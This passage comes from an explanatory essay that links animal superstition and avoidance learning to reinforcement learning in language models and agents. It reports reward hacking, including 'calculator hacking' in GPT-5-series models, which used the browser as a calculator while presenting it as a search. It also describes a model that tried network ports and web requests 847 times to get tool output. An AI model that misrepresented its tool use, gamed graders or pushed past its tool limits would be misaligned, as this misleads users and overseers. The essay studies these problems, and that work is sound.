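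The researchers had each version write a set of answers and assigned the answers random rewards. They then trained both versions on each set, so both learnt from the same text with the same rewards. They repeated this 16 times for each combination, with 500 updates per run.

| Who wrote the answers | Who learnt from them | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 0.6 | 9.5% |
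| Earlier version | Later version | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more than the earlier one from either set of answers. Reward misalignment cannot explain this, because the same right and wrong answers received the same rewards in both cases. The quality of the answers also seems to have mattered, since both versions gained more on average from the later version's answers.

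The most striking result, the rise to 80% on answers from a model that was nearly always wrong, came from a single run that gained 66.5 points. The average gain over all 16 runs was only 4.5 points, so the other 15 must have gained an average of about 0.4. Picking out the best run also requires knowing the right answers, which the training was meant to do without. The averages are a fairer measure of what random rewards do, though the best runs show that large gains are occasionally possible.

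In separate runs, where each version learnt from its own fresh answers, Mao and colleagues found three stages:

- Early in pretraining, the model barely improved even with correct rewards.
- By the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised its accuracy by 79.5 points on average and random ones by 4.3.
- Shortly into mid-training, random rewards raised it by 26.8 points on average, because four of the eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%.

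The last stage was unstable. Across 12 versions from mid-training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded 10 points in only three versions.

The problems were newly generated, so memorised test questions cannot explain all of these gains. The case against clipping is less direct because the two versions gave different probabilities to the same tokens, so the clip could have affected them differently even when the answers and rewards were identical. But the researchers saw a similar order of stages when they trained the model to imitate solutions with the numbers hidden, which involves no rewards.

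To find out what the model could be learning from, if not the reward, they also replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. Accuracy on real problems started at 20.5% and reached 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction seems to have been enough to make the model write as if it were solving a maths problem, and random rewards sometimes made it do so more reliably.

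No single explanation covers all these results. Memorised questions probably inflated the gains on MATH-500, and clipping can make a model rely more on its existing habits. But the experiments with identical rewards leave little doubt that what a model has already learnt affects how much it can gain. Mao and colleagues do not identify what changes inside the model between the two versions, and they acknowledge that it may learn only to write out its answers more reliably.

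### How close the parallel with pigeons is

Like Skinner's pigeons, which got food whatever they did, these models got rewards that did not depend on what they wrote. In both cases, the behaviour that became common depended a lot on tendencies the learner already had. Herrnstein argued that accidental rewards strengthen whatever an animal already does most, and clipping offers a mechanism for this. But food also drew out pecking in a bird that had not been pecking the wall at all, whereas a reward in GRPO is only a number in an update. The prompt is closer to food in this respect, since an instruction or a passage of filler text can bring out a different way of answering before any training.

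Whether the amplified behaviour is superstitious depends on the outcome. Writing code did not change the chance of winning the coin toss, so with respect to the reward it was a superstition. With respect to solving the problem, it often was not. Shao and colleagues tested this by making untrained models begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Accuracy on MATH-500 changed as follows:

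| Model | Usual prompt | Made to use Python |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8% | 15.2% |

Writing code thus helps one model and hurts another, and random rewards can't correct the habit where it hurts because they don't depend on what the model writes. One version of OLMo wrote code in 98% of its answers, and the code made them less accurate. Correct rewards reduced this habit, but random ones did not. When Shao and colleagues combined the boxed-answer reward with a rule against Python, that model gained 8.9 points, although the boxed-answer reward alone had made it worse.

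Across repeated runs, the language models varied more than the pigeons, which mostly ended up alike, but less than the two-button programs, whose preferences are pure chance. Shao and colleagues got consistent gains with clipping, but identical versions of OLMo trained with different random draws could end up either near where they started or more than 60 points higher. Pretraining seems to determine which habits random rewards can amplify, but whether they do so in a particular run depends heavily on chance.

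## Needless tool calls and verbal tics from misplaced rewards

The rewards developers normally use depend on what a model writes, unlike the coin tosses, but they can still strengthen the wrong behaviour. Some of the clearest evidence comes from an experiment on AI agents, which are language models that can call tools such as web search.

### A tag that triggers a web search

*Spurious Tool Use* trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 questions. Half were factual questions, which a web search helps to answer, and half were maths problems, which usually need a Python interpreter. The agent could use either tool on any question. The researchers added an irrelevant tag to every factual question but not to the maths problems. One tag imitated a label from a web index, another was the word "REFERENCE" in square brackets, and a third was an instruction to put the final answer between two markers.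 They trained a separate agent for each tag, using GRPO with eight answers per question and a reward of 1 for each correct final answer.

They then gave each agent maths problems with and without its tag. The maths problems used in training came from DeepMath, while GSM8K is a separate set of school-level word problems. The table shows how often the agents searched the web.

| Tag | DeepMath, with tag | DeepMath, without | GSM8K, with tag | GSM8K, without |
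|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 22.6% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
| Answer instruction | 23.4% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| "REFERENCE" | 9.5% | 1.8% | 21.3% | 1.2% |

The largest increase in the search rate was 39.2 percentage points. Before training, the same tags changed the rate by less than half a percentage point, so the effect came from training. The researchers ran each condition only once. All six comparisons point the same way, so the overall effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences between tags could be due to chance.

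### Why the needless search goes unpunished

An agent's chance of a right answer is a weighted average over the tools it might choose:

P(right) = Σ P(tool) × P(right given that tool)

A reward for right answers therefore discourages a tool only if the tool makes right answers less likely. Suppose an agent answers a maths problem eight times, always correctly, and searches the web in two of its attempts. All eight rewards are 1, so every advantage is zero and nothing discourages the two searches. If only six answers are right, each of the six has an advantage of +0.58 whether or not it includes a search, so GRPO strengthens any search it contains along with the rest of the answer.

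In the main runs, the agents saw no maths problems with a tag until after training. On every training question, an agent that searched when the question needed facts from the web would act the same as one that searched when the tag was present, so no reward could favour one policy over the other.

The researchers also mixed the questions, using the answer instruction as the tag. When maths problems made up 10% or 20% of the tagged questions, the tag still raised searches on DeepMath by about 12 points. When they made up 30% or more, the increase was at most about 2 points. With one run per mixture, it is hard to say whether there is a real threshold between 20% and 30%. The Roller Champions developers used a larger batch to remedy accidental pairings, but that would not help here because the pairing is built into the questions.

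Many of the needless searches did little harm. With the web-index label, the agent searched on two in five GSM8K problems, yet its accuracy was 83.0%, compared with 84.4% without the label. The answer instruction lowered accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%. The agent searched on only 9.5% of those problems, so even if every search had caused a wrong answer, the searches would explain only about four-fifths of the drop. The instruction probably also disrupted the agent's work in some other way.

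On a tagged maths problem, then, the search looks superstitious with respect to the reward, because the agent searches even though searching does not raise the chance of a right answer. Blocking the search tool on randomly chosen tagged problems would confirm this. But the habit began as a good policy, because in training the tag appeared only where searching was useful. The search became useless only when the tag appeared on a different kind of question. In Morse and Skinner's experiment, by contrast, the blue light that came to control pecking had no bearing on the food.

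### Tags took hold only for a well-learned tool

The researchers also ran the reverse experiment. They added tags that suggest Python, such as a header from a programming notebook, to the maths problems and then looked for needless Python calls on factual questions. They found little effect. The largest increase was 5.2 points, and an agent trained without any tags showed a 4.1-point increase when tested with the same tag.

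Their explanation is that the agent had learned to use one tool well but not the other. Over 30 training steps, accuracy on held-out factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on DeepMath stayed between 45% and 50%. If calling Python hardly changes the chance of a reward, training barely strengthens the call, and a tag that accompanies it gains little influence.

Another possibility was that the Python tags were weaker. To check this, the researchers swapped the tags, putting the Python tags on factual questions and the search tags on maths problems. The table gives the largest increase in needless calls for each combination, in percentage points. The first column of figures covers searches on maths problems, and the second covers Python calls on factual questions.

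| What the tag suggests | Tag on factual questions (search well learned) | Tag on maths problems (little learned) |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 39.2 | 2.2 |
| Python | 3.5 | 5.2 |

The effect was large only when the agent had learned to use the tool well and the tag's meaning fitted the tool. Since meaning mattered, the tags seem to have drawn on associations from pretraining, but those associations were too weak to trigger searches by themselves.

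The evidence about skill is less secure. It comes from one task that the agent learned and one that it did not, and the two also differ in subject and tool. Nobody has yet used this design to test an agent that has learned to use Python well and sees Python tags. Easier maths problems, on which the agent could improve, would make that test possible. The researchers' warning that more capable agents may be more prone to such shortcuts depends on the result.

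### A penalty for the call itself

To remove the habit, the researchers had a second language model, GPT-5 Nano, judge each tool call. The judge saw the question, the tool and the agent's input, and decided whether a competent model could have answered without that tool. Each unnecessary call reduced the reward by 0.5.

In the example of eight right answers, the two with a needless search now earn 0.5 each and the other six still earn 1. All eight previously had an advantage of zero, but now the two have −1.73 and the six have +0.58. A penalty of 0.05 would produce the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. The size of the penalty matters only when the group mixes right and wrong answers.

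With the penalty, no tag raised searches on maths problems by more than 0.3 points. Accuracy on tagged GSM8K problems was about 92%, higher than the unpenalised agents achieved with the same tags. However, the published tests of the penalty cover only maths problems, and an agent that had stopped searching would do equally well on those. Tests on factual questions would show whether the penalised agent still searches when it should. The judge's instructions also classed double-checking as unnecessary, so the penalty could discourage rechecks that find real errors.

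### Calculations presented as searches

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a different habit of tool use in ChatGPT, "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. The habit appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5-series models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists it among deceptive behaviours as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations".

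OpenAI classes the habit as reward hacking, which implies that it raised the model's score in training. This would happen if the grader gave credit for any use of the web tool without checking its purpose, because adding two numbers in the browser would score as highly as looking something up. The system card's name for the habit suggests another possible advantage, which is that a calculation, unlike a real search, produces no sources that the answer may then have to cite. In either case the grading was at fault, and the habit was not superstitious in training because it did raise the score.

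The behaviour lasted beyond the model in which it first appeared. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) reports 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.2 and 35.2 from GPT-5.4. The behaviour had become superstitious if the graders no longer favoured it by then, but these rates don't show whether they did. The rise is not good evidence that the behaviour was being rewarded again either, because rates of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use than from one model to the next.

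Williams and colleagues had forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, about a twentieth of the rate they later observed. To make the forecast, they took real conversations with an earlier model, replaced the last reply with one from GPT-5.4, and counted how often the new model misbehaved. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product. The habit may therefore depend on details of how the browser tool works or how the product presents it, much as the needless searches depended on a tag.

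The researchers say an automated review of simulated replies would still have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 was released, even though the conversations came from a model that did not have the habit.

### Rewarding a playful style and getting goblins

Sometimes the rewarded habit is the use of a particular word. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how its models came to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures so often in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The company first noticed this while investigating complaints that the model was too familiar with users, and did not find it especially alarming. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4.

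The main clue was an optional ChatGPT personality called Nerdy, whose instructions asked for a playful and enthusiastic mentor. It produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as ChatGPT produced without it.

The instructions alone could explain part of that difference, since they asked for playful language. To test whether training had added to it, OpenAI compared outputs for the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined. A reward unaffected by these words would do so in about half. The percentage does not measure how much higher the scores were.

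It also doesn't establish whether the word itself raised the score. Outputs with goblins may have been more playful in other ways, in which case the reward was working as intended and the goblins were coincidental. Mentioning them would then have been superstitious from the start, under the definitions used here. If the grader specifically favoured creatures, as OpenAI concludes, the habit came from a faulty grader. Training would make the word more common in either case. Replacing each goblin with an equally playful metaphor and scoring the text again would help to decide between the two explanations.

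The preference need not have been strong. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which the researchers scored every output with two AI judges that had different preferences. They divided the reward into the judges' average score, c, and half the difference between their scores, s:

r = c + αs

With α = 1, the model trained on one judge's ordinary scores and picked up a trait related to that judge's preference. With α = 0, it trained only on what the two judges had in common. It still learned the task format, but it did not pick up the trait in either of the settings where the researchers tried this. The part of the reward that transferred the trait made up only a few per cent of the reward's variance. Replacing the scores with ranks made no detectable difference in two settings, so a judge can pass on a preference through how it orders the outputs, even if the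 gaps between their scores are small. In one of the settings, however, the trait transferred with only one of three wordings of the judge's preference, so the transfer can be fragile.

### How the goblins reached other settings

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to outputs with the Nerdy instructions. But as creature words became more common in those outputs during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in outputs without the instructions.

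A simple model of word choice shows how this could happen. A language model chooses each token with a softmax, as the two-button program chose its buttons. Suppose training under the Nerdy instructions raises the score of "goblin" by 1.1 in every context, because the same network produces the text in all of them. Wherever the word is rare, its probability then roughly triples, since e^1.1 is about 3. If the probability was 1 in 1,000 with the Nerdy instructions and 1 in 100,000 without them, it rises to about 3 in 1,000 and 3 in 100,000.

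Preventing this would require something in training that discourages the habit. A reward for correct code or a useful summary does not discourage goblins if mentioning them has no effect on the score, just as a reward for right answers does not discourage a needless search. In such settings the goblins were superstitious because they did not affect the reward, whatever had caused them under the Nerdy instructions. If the grader did favour creatures, the habit began as reward hacking and became superstitious when it spread to these settings.

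The reuse of the model's own outputs probably spread it further. OpenAI describes the following loop:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded outputs contain a distinctive verbal tic.
3. The model produces the tic more often.
4. Developers use some of the model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given text.
5. The model produces the tic more readily still.

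This resembles Skinner's loop, but imitation alone does not make a word more common. If developers fine-tuned a model on a random sample of its own outputs, the model would on average use the word as often as before. The loop makes the word more common only if the training examples contain it more often than the model's usual outputs do, either because the examples come from a setting where the word is common or because a grader preferred outputs that contained it.

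Mixing outputs from different settings would be enough to spread the habit to ordinary use. Suppose 5% of Nerdy outputs mention goblins but only 0.05% of ordinary ones do. If a tenth of the training examples come from Nerdy outputs and the developers leave out the Nerdy instructions, 0.545% of the examples will mention goblins. A model that imitates them faithfully will mention goblins about 11 times as often in ordinary use as before, without any further reward for it.

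GPT-5.5 was released without the Nerdy personality, but it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in its fine-tuning data. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

This is good evidence that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy instructions, but weaker evidence that the Nerdy reward was its only source. Something else in the training data could have made creature words more common both with and without the instructions. Training two copies of a model, identical except for that reward, would measure how much it contributed. Later training could also have rewarded the goblins again. OpenAI notes that a model's outputs may be reused as preference data, which are used to train a grader to judge which of two answers is better. If the preferred answers contained more goblins,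 the new grader could favour them in every setting.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of creatures fell. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures, and it filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress the habit. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction bans mentioning creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. Such an instruction changes what the model does while it is present but leaves the learned tendency in place. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction.

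### Giving an answer that the model's own reasoning rejects

A faulty grader can also reward a wrong answer while the model continues to reason correctly. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a behaviour that Anthropic observed in training and calls "answer thrashing". In one example, the model repeatedly worked out that the area of a triangle was 24, wrote 48, noticed the mistake and wrote 48 again. At one point it wrote that a demon had possessed it. Its last line of working gave 24, but its final answer was 48.

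The correct answer was 24, but the training answer key was wrong, so the model had received a higher reward for 48. Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems with such errors. Its researchers traced the 48 to an internal feature, a pattern of activity associated with saying "48", which was already active while the model read the problem. A second method of interpreting the model's activity produced a description of a familiar geometry problem whose standard answer is 48. The model had apparently memorised 48 and could produce it without working through the problem.

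A reward for the final answer can teach a model to give a wrong answer without damaging its reasoning. Training keeps strengthening the ability to solve equations correctly because it helps on thousands of other problems. On this problem, a correct derivation followed by 48 received the same reward as a mistaken derivation that led to 48. Training therefore reinforced the wrong answer but did little to change the steps before it. Answering 48 did raise the score, so it was not superstitious with respect to the reward.

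Anthropic revised its explanation in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It found thrashing in other situations too, such as when the model was trying to write a variable name in code, and concluded that memorised sequences of text can cause it even without a wrong answer key. It estimates that thrashing occurs in about 0.01% of training transcripts, around 70% less often than with Opus 4.6. The model usually recovers and gives the right output, but occasionally it gives up and returns empty output, such as a list with no items.

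When no faulty reward is involved, thrashing is closer to compulsion than to superstition. The model repeats an output that doesn't help and sometimes fails the task as a result. Its text also shows awareness that the output is wrong, which Luigjes and colleagues' definition of compulsion requires. The definition also requires a feeling of having to act, which still can't be tested. Anthropic found that a feature linked to panic and anxiety was active during thrashing, but it was also active in many long stretches of reasoning with no sign of distress. Thrashing also lacks the usual purpose of a compulsion, since writing 48 doesn't prevent a harm or settle a doubt.

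Anthropic also describes a case of repetition that is harder to call compulsive. Claude Mythos Preview needed output from a command-line tool that returned none, and made 847 attempts to get it. It tried writing the output into file names, opening network ports and sending information through requests for web addresses. Most of these attempts were probably wasted, but the model kept changing its method, and any attempt might have worked.

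## Avoidance that continues after the danger has ended

Most of the useless actions described so far persisted because the learner kept receiving rewards, but an action can also persist because an expected harm does not occur. Active avoidance means performing an action to prevent an expected harm, and passive avoidance means holding back from an action for the same reason. Both are hard to unlearn because a learner that always avoids a harm never finds out whether the danger has ended.

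### Dogs that kept jumping

In the early 1950s the psychologist Richard Solomon and his colleagues put dogs in a box divided into two compartments by a barrier. A warning signal came on, and ten seconds later the floor of the dog's compartment gave it a painful shock. At first the dogs jumped the barrier only after the shock had started. Before long they jumped as soon as the signal came on and so avoided the shock.

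The experimenters then turned the shock off and kept presenting the signal. In the simplest version of the test, they gave the dogs 200 such trials, and the dogs continued to jump. In their review *Avoidance learning*, Krypotos, Effting and colleagues (2015) treat this persistence as one of the main facts that a theory of avoidance has to explain. Solomon's team also tried to stop the jumping, either by blocking the way with a sheet of glass on some trials or by shocking the dogs for jumping. Neither measure alone stopped most of the dogs, but the two together usually did.

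Jumping was useful while the shock was on. Once it was off, the dogs were equally safe on either side, so the contingency was zero and the jumping had become superstitious. The dogs that kept jumping into a shock also fit the working definition of compulsion, because jumping left them worse off.

Skinner's pigeon kept hopping long after its feeder stopped, but it could learn from the missing food. A dog that jumps every time the signal comes on has no such evidence to learn from, because nothing bad happens after it jumps, whether the shock is on or off.

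### What reinforces the jump

Early psychologists treated avoidance as a reflex. In Vladimir Bekhterev's experiments, a dog flexed its leg at a signal that had preceded shock, much as Pavlov's dogs salivated at a signal for food. Krypotos and colleagues give two reasons to doubt the comparison. Salivating is automatic, while the avoidance response is usually voluntary. Pavlov's dogs also got their food whether or not they salivated, whereas flexing the leg cancelled the shock, which suggests that the movement is reinforced by its consequence. But that consequence is the absence of a shock, and the behaviourists who then dominated psychology did not accept that something that never happened could cause behaviour.

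Orval Mowrer's two-factor theory offered a way out:

1. The signal repeatedly precedes the shock, so the animal comes to fear the signal.
2. An action that ends the signal, or takes the animal away from it, reduces the fear. This relief reinforces the action.

The reinforcer is now something that does happen, a drop in fear, and the missing shock is only a by-product.

Solomon's dogs kept jumping after the shock was turned off, which is a problem for this theory. Once the signal comes without the shock, the fear should fade, the relief should fade with it, and the jumping should stop. Krypotos and colleagues conclude that avoidance does not always need fear. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it supports the conclusion only if the dogs had stopped being afraid. A dog that jumps after two seconds is exposed to the signal for only two seconds, so its fear has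 little chance to fade. Krypotos and colleagues also note that fear returned when the dogs were unable to jump.

Exposure therapy, in which patients face what they fear, provides more direct evidence. Patients improve about as much when they leave the feared situation while still afraid as when they stay until their fear subsides. Therapists used to keep patients in the situation until the fear subsided, on the theory that the relief of leaving early would reinforce avoidance.

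The theory also doesn't easily explain how rats learn to avoid shocks delivered at fixed intervals without any signal, though its defenders can answer that the passage of time serves as the signal. It is harder to explain why animals readily learn to avoid a shock even when their response doesn't turn off the warning, since they then have no obvious source of relief. One possible explanation is that the response produces other changes, such as new surroundings or the feel of the movement, which come to signal safety. Robert Rescorla and Vincent LoLordo showed that dogs do learn safety signals. Their dogs jumped a barrier when they heard a tone that had preceded shock, and held back when they heard one that had signalled no shock.

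As with the pigeons, prior behaviour matters. Rats learn to avoid a shock much faster by running than by moving their tails. The psychologist Robert Bolles proposed that a frightened animal is limited at first to its species' natural defences, such as fleeing, freezing and fighting, and needs no reinforcement to perform them. This explains why a dog would learn so quickly to jump away, but it explains less well how rats learn to press a bar. They learn faster if the press also opens the way to a safe place than if it only cancels the shock, so what follows the action must matter too.

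### Relief as a prediction error

A standard design in reinforcement learning closely resembles Mowrer's two stages. An actor-critic learner has a critic, which estimates the value V of each situation, and an actor, which holds the policy. Both learn from the same prediction error. Without discounting, it is

δ = R + V(new situation) − V(old situation)

The critic's low value for the warning signal corresponds to fear. The positive prediction error on reaching safety corresponds to relief and makes the actor more likely to jump next time.

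Suppose a few shocks have brought the value of the signal down to −8. The safe side is worth 0, jumping takes effort worth 1, and the critic's step size is 0.5. The dog now jumps every time:

| Jump | Value of signal before | Prediction error | Value of signal after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | −8 | +7 | −4.5 |
| 2nd | −4.5 | +3.5 | −2.75 |
| 3rd | −2.75 | +1.75 | −1.88 |
| 10th | −1.01 | +0.01 | −1.01 |

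The dog's fear fades until it expects only the effort of jumping, and its relief after each jump fades too. In Mowrer's theory, relief reinforces jumping, so the jumping should then die out. In the actor-critic version, it continues because a prediction error of zero doesn't change the policy. Jumping weakens only if it produces a negative error, which cannot happen until the dog has tried staying and found it safe.

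Even if the dog stays put on the eleventh trial and no shock comes, it learns little, because the prediction error is only about +1, the effort it saved by not jumping. If jumping took no effort, the signal's value would have risen to 0, and staying put without a shock would produce no prediction error. A calm dog therefore learns less from staying put safely than a frightened one does.

This version explains how avoidance can continue after fear has faded, but not why the fear returned when the dogs could not jump. The critic has a single value for the signal, and by the tenth jump that value is close to zero. To become afraid again, the dog must have kept a separate expectation of what would happen if it stayed. Martin Seligman and James Johnston built their theory of avoidance around such expectations. In their theory, the animal expects a shock if it does not respond and no shock if it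 does, and each successful response confirms the second expectation without testing the first. Peter Lovibond later added that the expectation of harm generates fear, which would explain why a dog that can no longer jump becomes frightened again.

### What it takes to leave out a ritual

The basic update rule can represent these expectations if the learner keeps separate estimates for performing and omitting an action. Suppose a learner once omitted a ritual and suffered a harm with a reward of −10. With a step size of 0.5, its estimate for omitting the ritual fell from 0 to −5. Its estimate for performing the ritual is −1 because of the effort involved. The danger has since ended, or perhaps the harm was just a coincidence.

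Like the agent that kept pressing the dead button, a learner that always takes the action with the higher estimate will never omit the ritual again, so its estimate for omitting stays at −5 no matter how long the world has been safe.

Suppose the learner omits the ritual at random on 5% of trials. Each safe omission halves the estimate, from −5 to −2.5, then −1.25, then −0.625. After the third, omitting the ritual looks better than performing it. Three omissions take about 60 trials on average, and about four in ten learners will need more than that. If somebody prevents the ritual, three trials are enough.

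Many programs explore less evenly. A softmax policy, for example, omits the ritual less often when the estimated value of omitting it is lower. If the policy applies the softmax directly to these estimates, the gap of 4 between the two options means the learner at first omits the ritual on about 1 trial in 56. Had the original harm been 20, the estimate for omitting would be −10 and the gap 9, and the learner would omit on only about 1 trial in 8,100. The random explorer would need just one extra omission to drop the ritual, or about 20 more trials. When exploration depends on the estimates, doubling the harm can therefore make a temporary habit practically permanent.

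Experiments support the idea behind the three-trial remedy. According to Krypotos and colleagues, exposure to a feared thing reduces later avoidance if the therapist or experimenter blocks every means of escape, but exposure without blocking often does not. The arithmetic, however, assumes that the learner treats a blocked trial as evidence about what happens whenever it omits the avoidance response. A dog behind glass may learn only that the signal is harmless when the glass is there, which could be one reason the glass worked so poorly.

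People can also replace the blocked action with a less visible one. Krypotos and colleagues give the example of somebody who fears panic attacks and flies with a tranquilliser in their pocket. When the flight passes without panic, the passenger credits the pill, even if it stayed in the pocket. The passenger has flown many times but never without the pill, so the estimate of −5 from the earlier example has not changed.

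### The hot stove effect

Mark Twain remarked that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will not sit on one again, but will not sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001) named this pattern the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as information restriction*. They suggested that repeating what succeeded and dropping what failed can produce the aversion to risk and change that people and organisations often seem to have. This aversion is usually attributed to cautious traits.

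Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* attributes persistent avoidance to how learners correct their errors. A learner that overestimates an option keeps choosing it and discovers the mistake, but one that underestimates the option avoids it and so gets no new evidence to correct the estimate.

In a simple example, many learners can either do nothing or take a gamble that gains or loses 10 with equal probability, and so is worth 0 on average. Each learner starts with an estimate of its value of 0, tries the gamble once, updates with a step size of 0.5, and continues only while its estimate is above 0. Half lose on the first try and stop at −5. The others continue until their first loss, which always takes the estimate below 0. Every learner therefore stops with a negative estimate of a fair gamble, and the final estimates average about −3.3.

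The effect requires that a learner find out about an option only by choosing it. If the learners could watch the gamble without taking it, their estimates would keep changing and would average about 0. The outcome must also vary, by chance or because the world changes, since avoiding a stove that is always hot is not a mistake. Finally, the learner's estimates must influence how often it tries the option. Denrell shows that the bias remains even if learners sample the option less often instead of avoiding it entirely. Even among Bayesian learners, which update their beliefs by the rules of probability, most underestimate an option's value.

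The ritual example meets these conditions, and the effect can trap even a learner that explores. Suppose omitting the ritual still leads to the harm of 10 on 5% of occasions, while performing it prevents the harm completely. Omitting the ritual then loses 0.5 on average, half as much as performing it. But each time the harm occurs, the learner that omits at random on 5% of trials goes back to the ritual for about 60 trials. It then omits the ritual freely for only about 20 trials before the next harm. It therefore performs the ritual about three-quarters of the time, even though it would do better without it.

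### A useless taboo that helped a group learn

Other learners can also keep avoidance going by punishing the avoided action. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated agents that punished one another for eating certain berries, one of which was harmless.

The agents lived in a small two-dimensional world with berries in 24 colours. Each population had 12 agents, which learnt separately by an actor-critic method. Eight of them played in each episode, which lasted 1,000 steps. A berry earned 4 points. One colour was poisonous, and 100 steps after eating a berry of that colour, an agent began to earn only 1 point per berry.

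An agent could fire a beam at a neighbour, which normally took 20 points from the shooter and 35 from the target. If an agent ate a forbidden berry, it changed colour in the eyes of the others, though it could not see its own mark. Shooting a marked agent earned the shooter a net 15 points and removed the mark. The researchers compared three sets of rules:

| Rules | Forbidden berries | Result |
|---|---|---|
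| None | None | Agents never learnt to avoid the poison |
| Important rule | The poisonous one | Agents learnt to avoid it |
| Silly rule | The poisonous one and a harmless one | Agents learnt to avoid the poison faster |

Without rules, the agents failed at credit assignment. The main problem was that an agent eats many berries in the 100 steps before a loss, and any of them could have caused it. Discounting contributed little, since at the agents' discount rate of 0.99 a loss 100 steps away still counts for 37% of its size. A punishment comes much sooner after the berry that triggered it, so the agents can identify the poisonous colour more easily.

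However, the agents first had to learn to punish. They began by firing at random, but shooting unmarked neighbours lost them points, and they soon stopped doing it. Then they got better at chasing and hitting marked ones. They started to avoid the forbidden berries only when punishment had become common, and then there was less to punish.

Forbidding a harmless berry as well as the poisonous one helped with the middle stage, in which agents learnt to punish. Chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whichever berry it ate, while agents must learn to avoid each colour separately. With two forbidden berries, there were more marked agents to practise on early in training, so the agents became better at punishing and learnt sooner to avoid the poisonous berry.

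The benefit was temporary. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods, and groups with the silly rule earned more than groups with only the important rule in the fourth, fifth and sixth. The difference in the sixth could be due to chance, given the number of comparisons. These earnings already account for punishment, which loses the group 20 points per hit if the target is marked and 55 if it is not.

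The comparison between the rules is good evidence that the extra taboo caused the improvement, because the researchers set the rules and trained 15 separate populations under each of the two schemes with taboos. The evidence that the taboo worked by giving agents practice at punishing is weaker. Populations that punished more early on spent less time poisoned later, with a correlation of −0.79 under the important rule. Under the silly rule the correlation was −0.39, which could be due to chance. When tested alone in a room with a single berry or a marked agent, agents trained under the silly rule were quicker to punish and more reluctant to eat the poison. These tests confirm what the agents had learnt, but not that one skill led to the other. Giving some populations extra marked agents to shoot, without adding a second taboo, would test that directly.

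For an individual agent, avoiding the harmless berry made sense. Eating it earned 4 points and risked losing 35, so it was worth eating only if the chance of punishment was below 4 in 35, or about 11%. The threshold was actually lower, because other berries were plentiful and an agent that passed one up lost less than 4 points. Avoiding the berry was superstitious as a defence against poisoning, which it did nothing to prevent, but not as a defence against punishment.

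Köster and colleagues chose the forbidden colours themselves and supplied the reward for enforcing them, so they did not model how such a rule arises. They also did not test what happens when enforcement ends. If the environment stopped marking agents that ate the harmless berry, other agents would have no reason to punish them, and the berry would again be worth 4 points. But an agent would discover this only by eating one. The training method gave agents a small incentive to keep their actions varied, so some would probably try it eventually. Until then, like Solomon's dogs, they would keep avoiding a harm that had already ended.

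## A model of compulsion with unequal memory for reward and punishment

In OCD, obsessions are unwanted thoughts that keep coming back, such as a doubt about whether the door is locked, and compulsions are the acts people perform to quiet them. The act brings relief, but the doubt soon returns. In 2022 Yuki Sakai, Yutaka Sakai and colleagues in Japan proposed a reason why learning from reward and punishment might not break this cycle, even though someone who goes through it many times a day has plenty of evidence that it makes life worse. In their model, the learner attributes an outcome to many past actions when it is better than expected, but to only a few when it is worse.

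### An obsession the agent chooses to enter

Sato, Shimomura and Morita (2023), in *Opponent learning with different representations in the cortico-basal ganglia pathways*, reuse the simulated world from the 2022 model and give its numbers. It has two states:

- In the relief state, intrusive thoughts come up now and then. The agent can ignore them and stay where it is, or take them seriously, which always leads to the obsession state. The model calls this second choice the abnormal reaction.
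- In the obsession state, the agent can perform the compulsion, which costs 0.01 and has a 50% chance of bringing it back to relief. It can also do something else, which costs nothing but has only a 10% chance. Each time the agent fails to get out, it loses 1.

The compulsion in this world raises the chance of relief from 10% to 50%, so it is not superstitious. An agent that uses it suffers one loss on average before relief, compared with nine for an agent that does not. The mistake is reacting to intrusive thoughts in the first place, because an agent that ignores them never loses anything. The model therefore has to explain why some agents keep reacting to them.

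### Two traces in place of one

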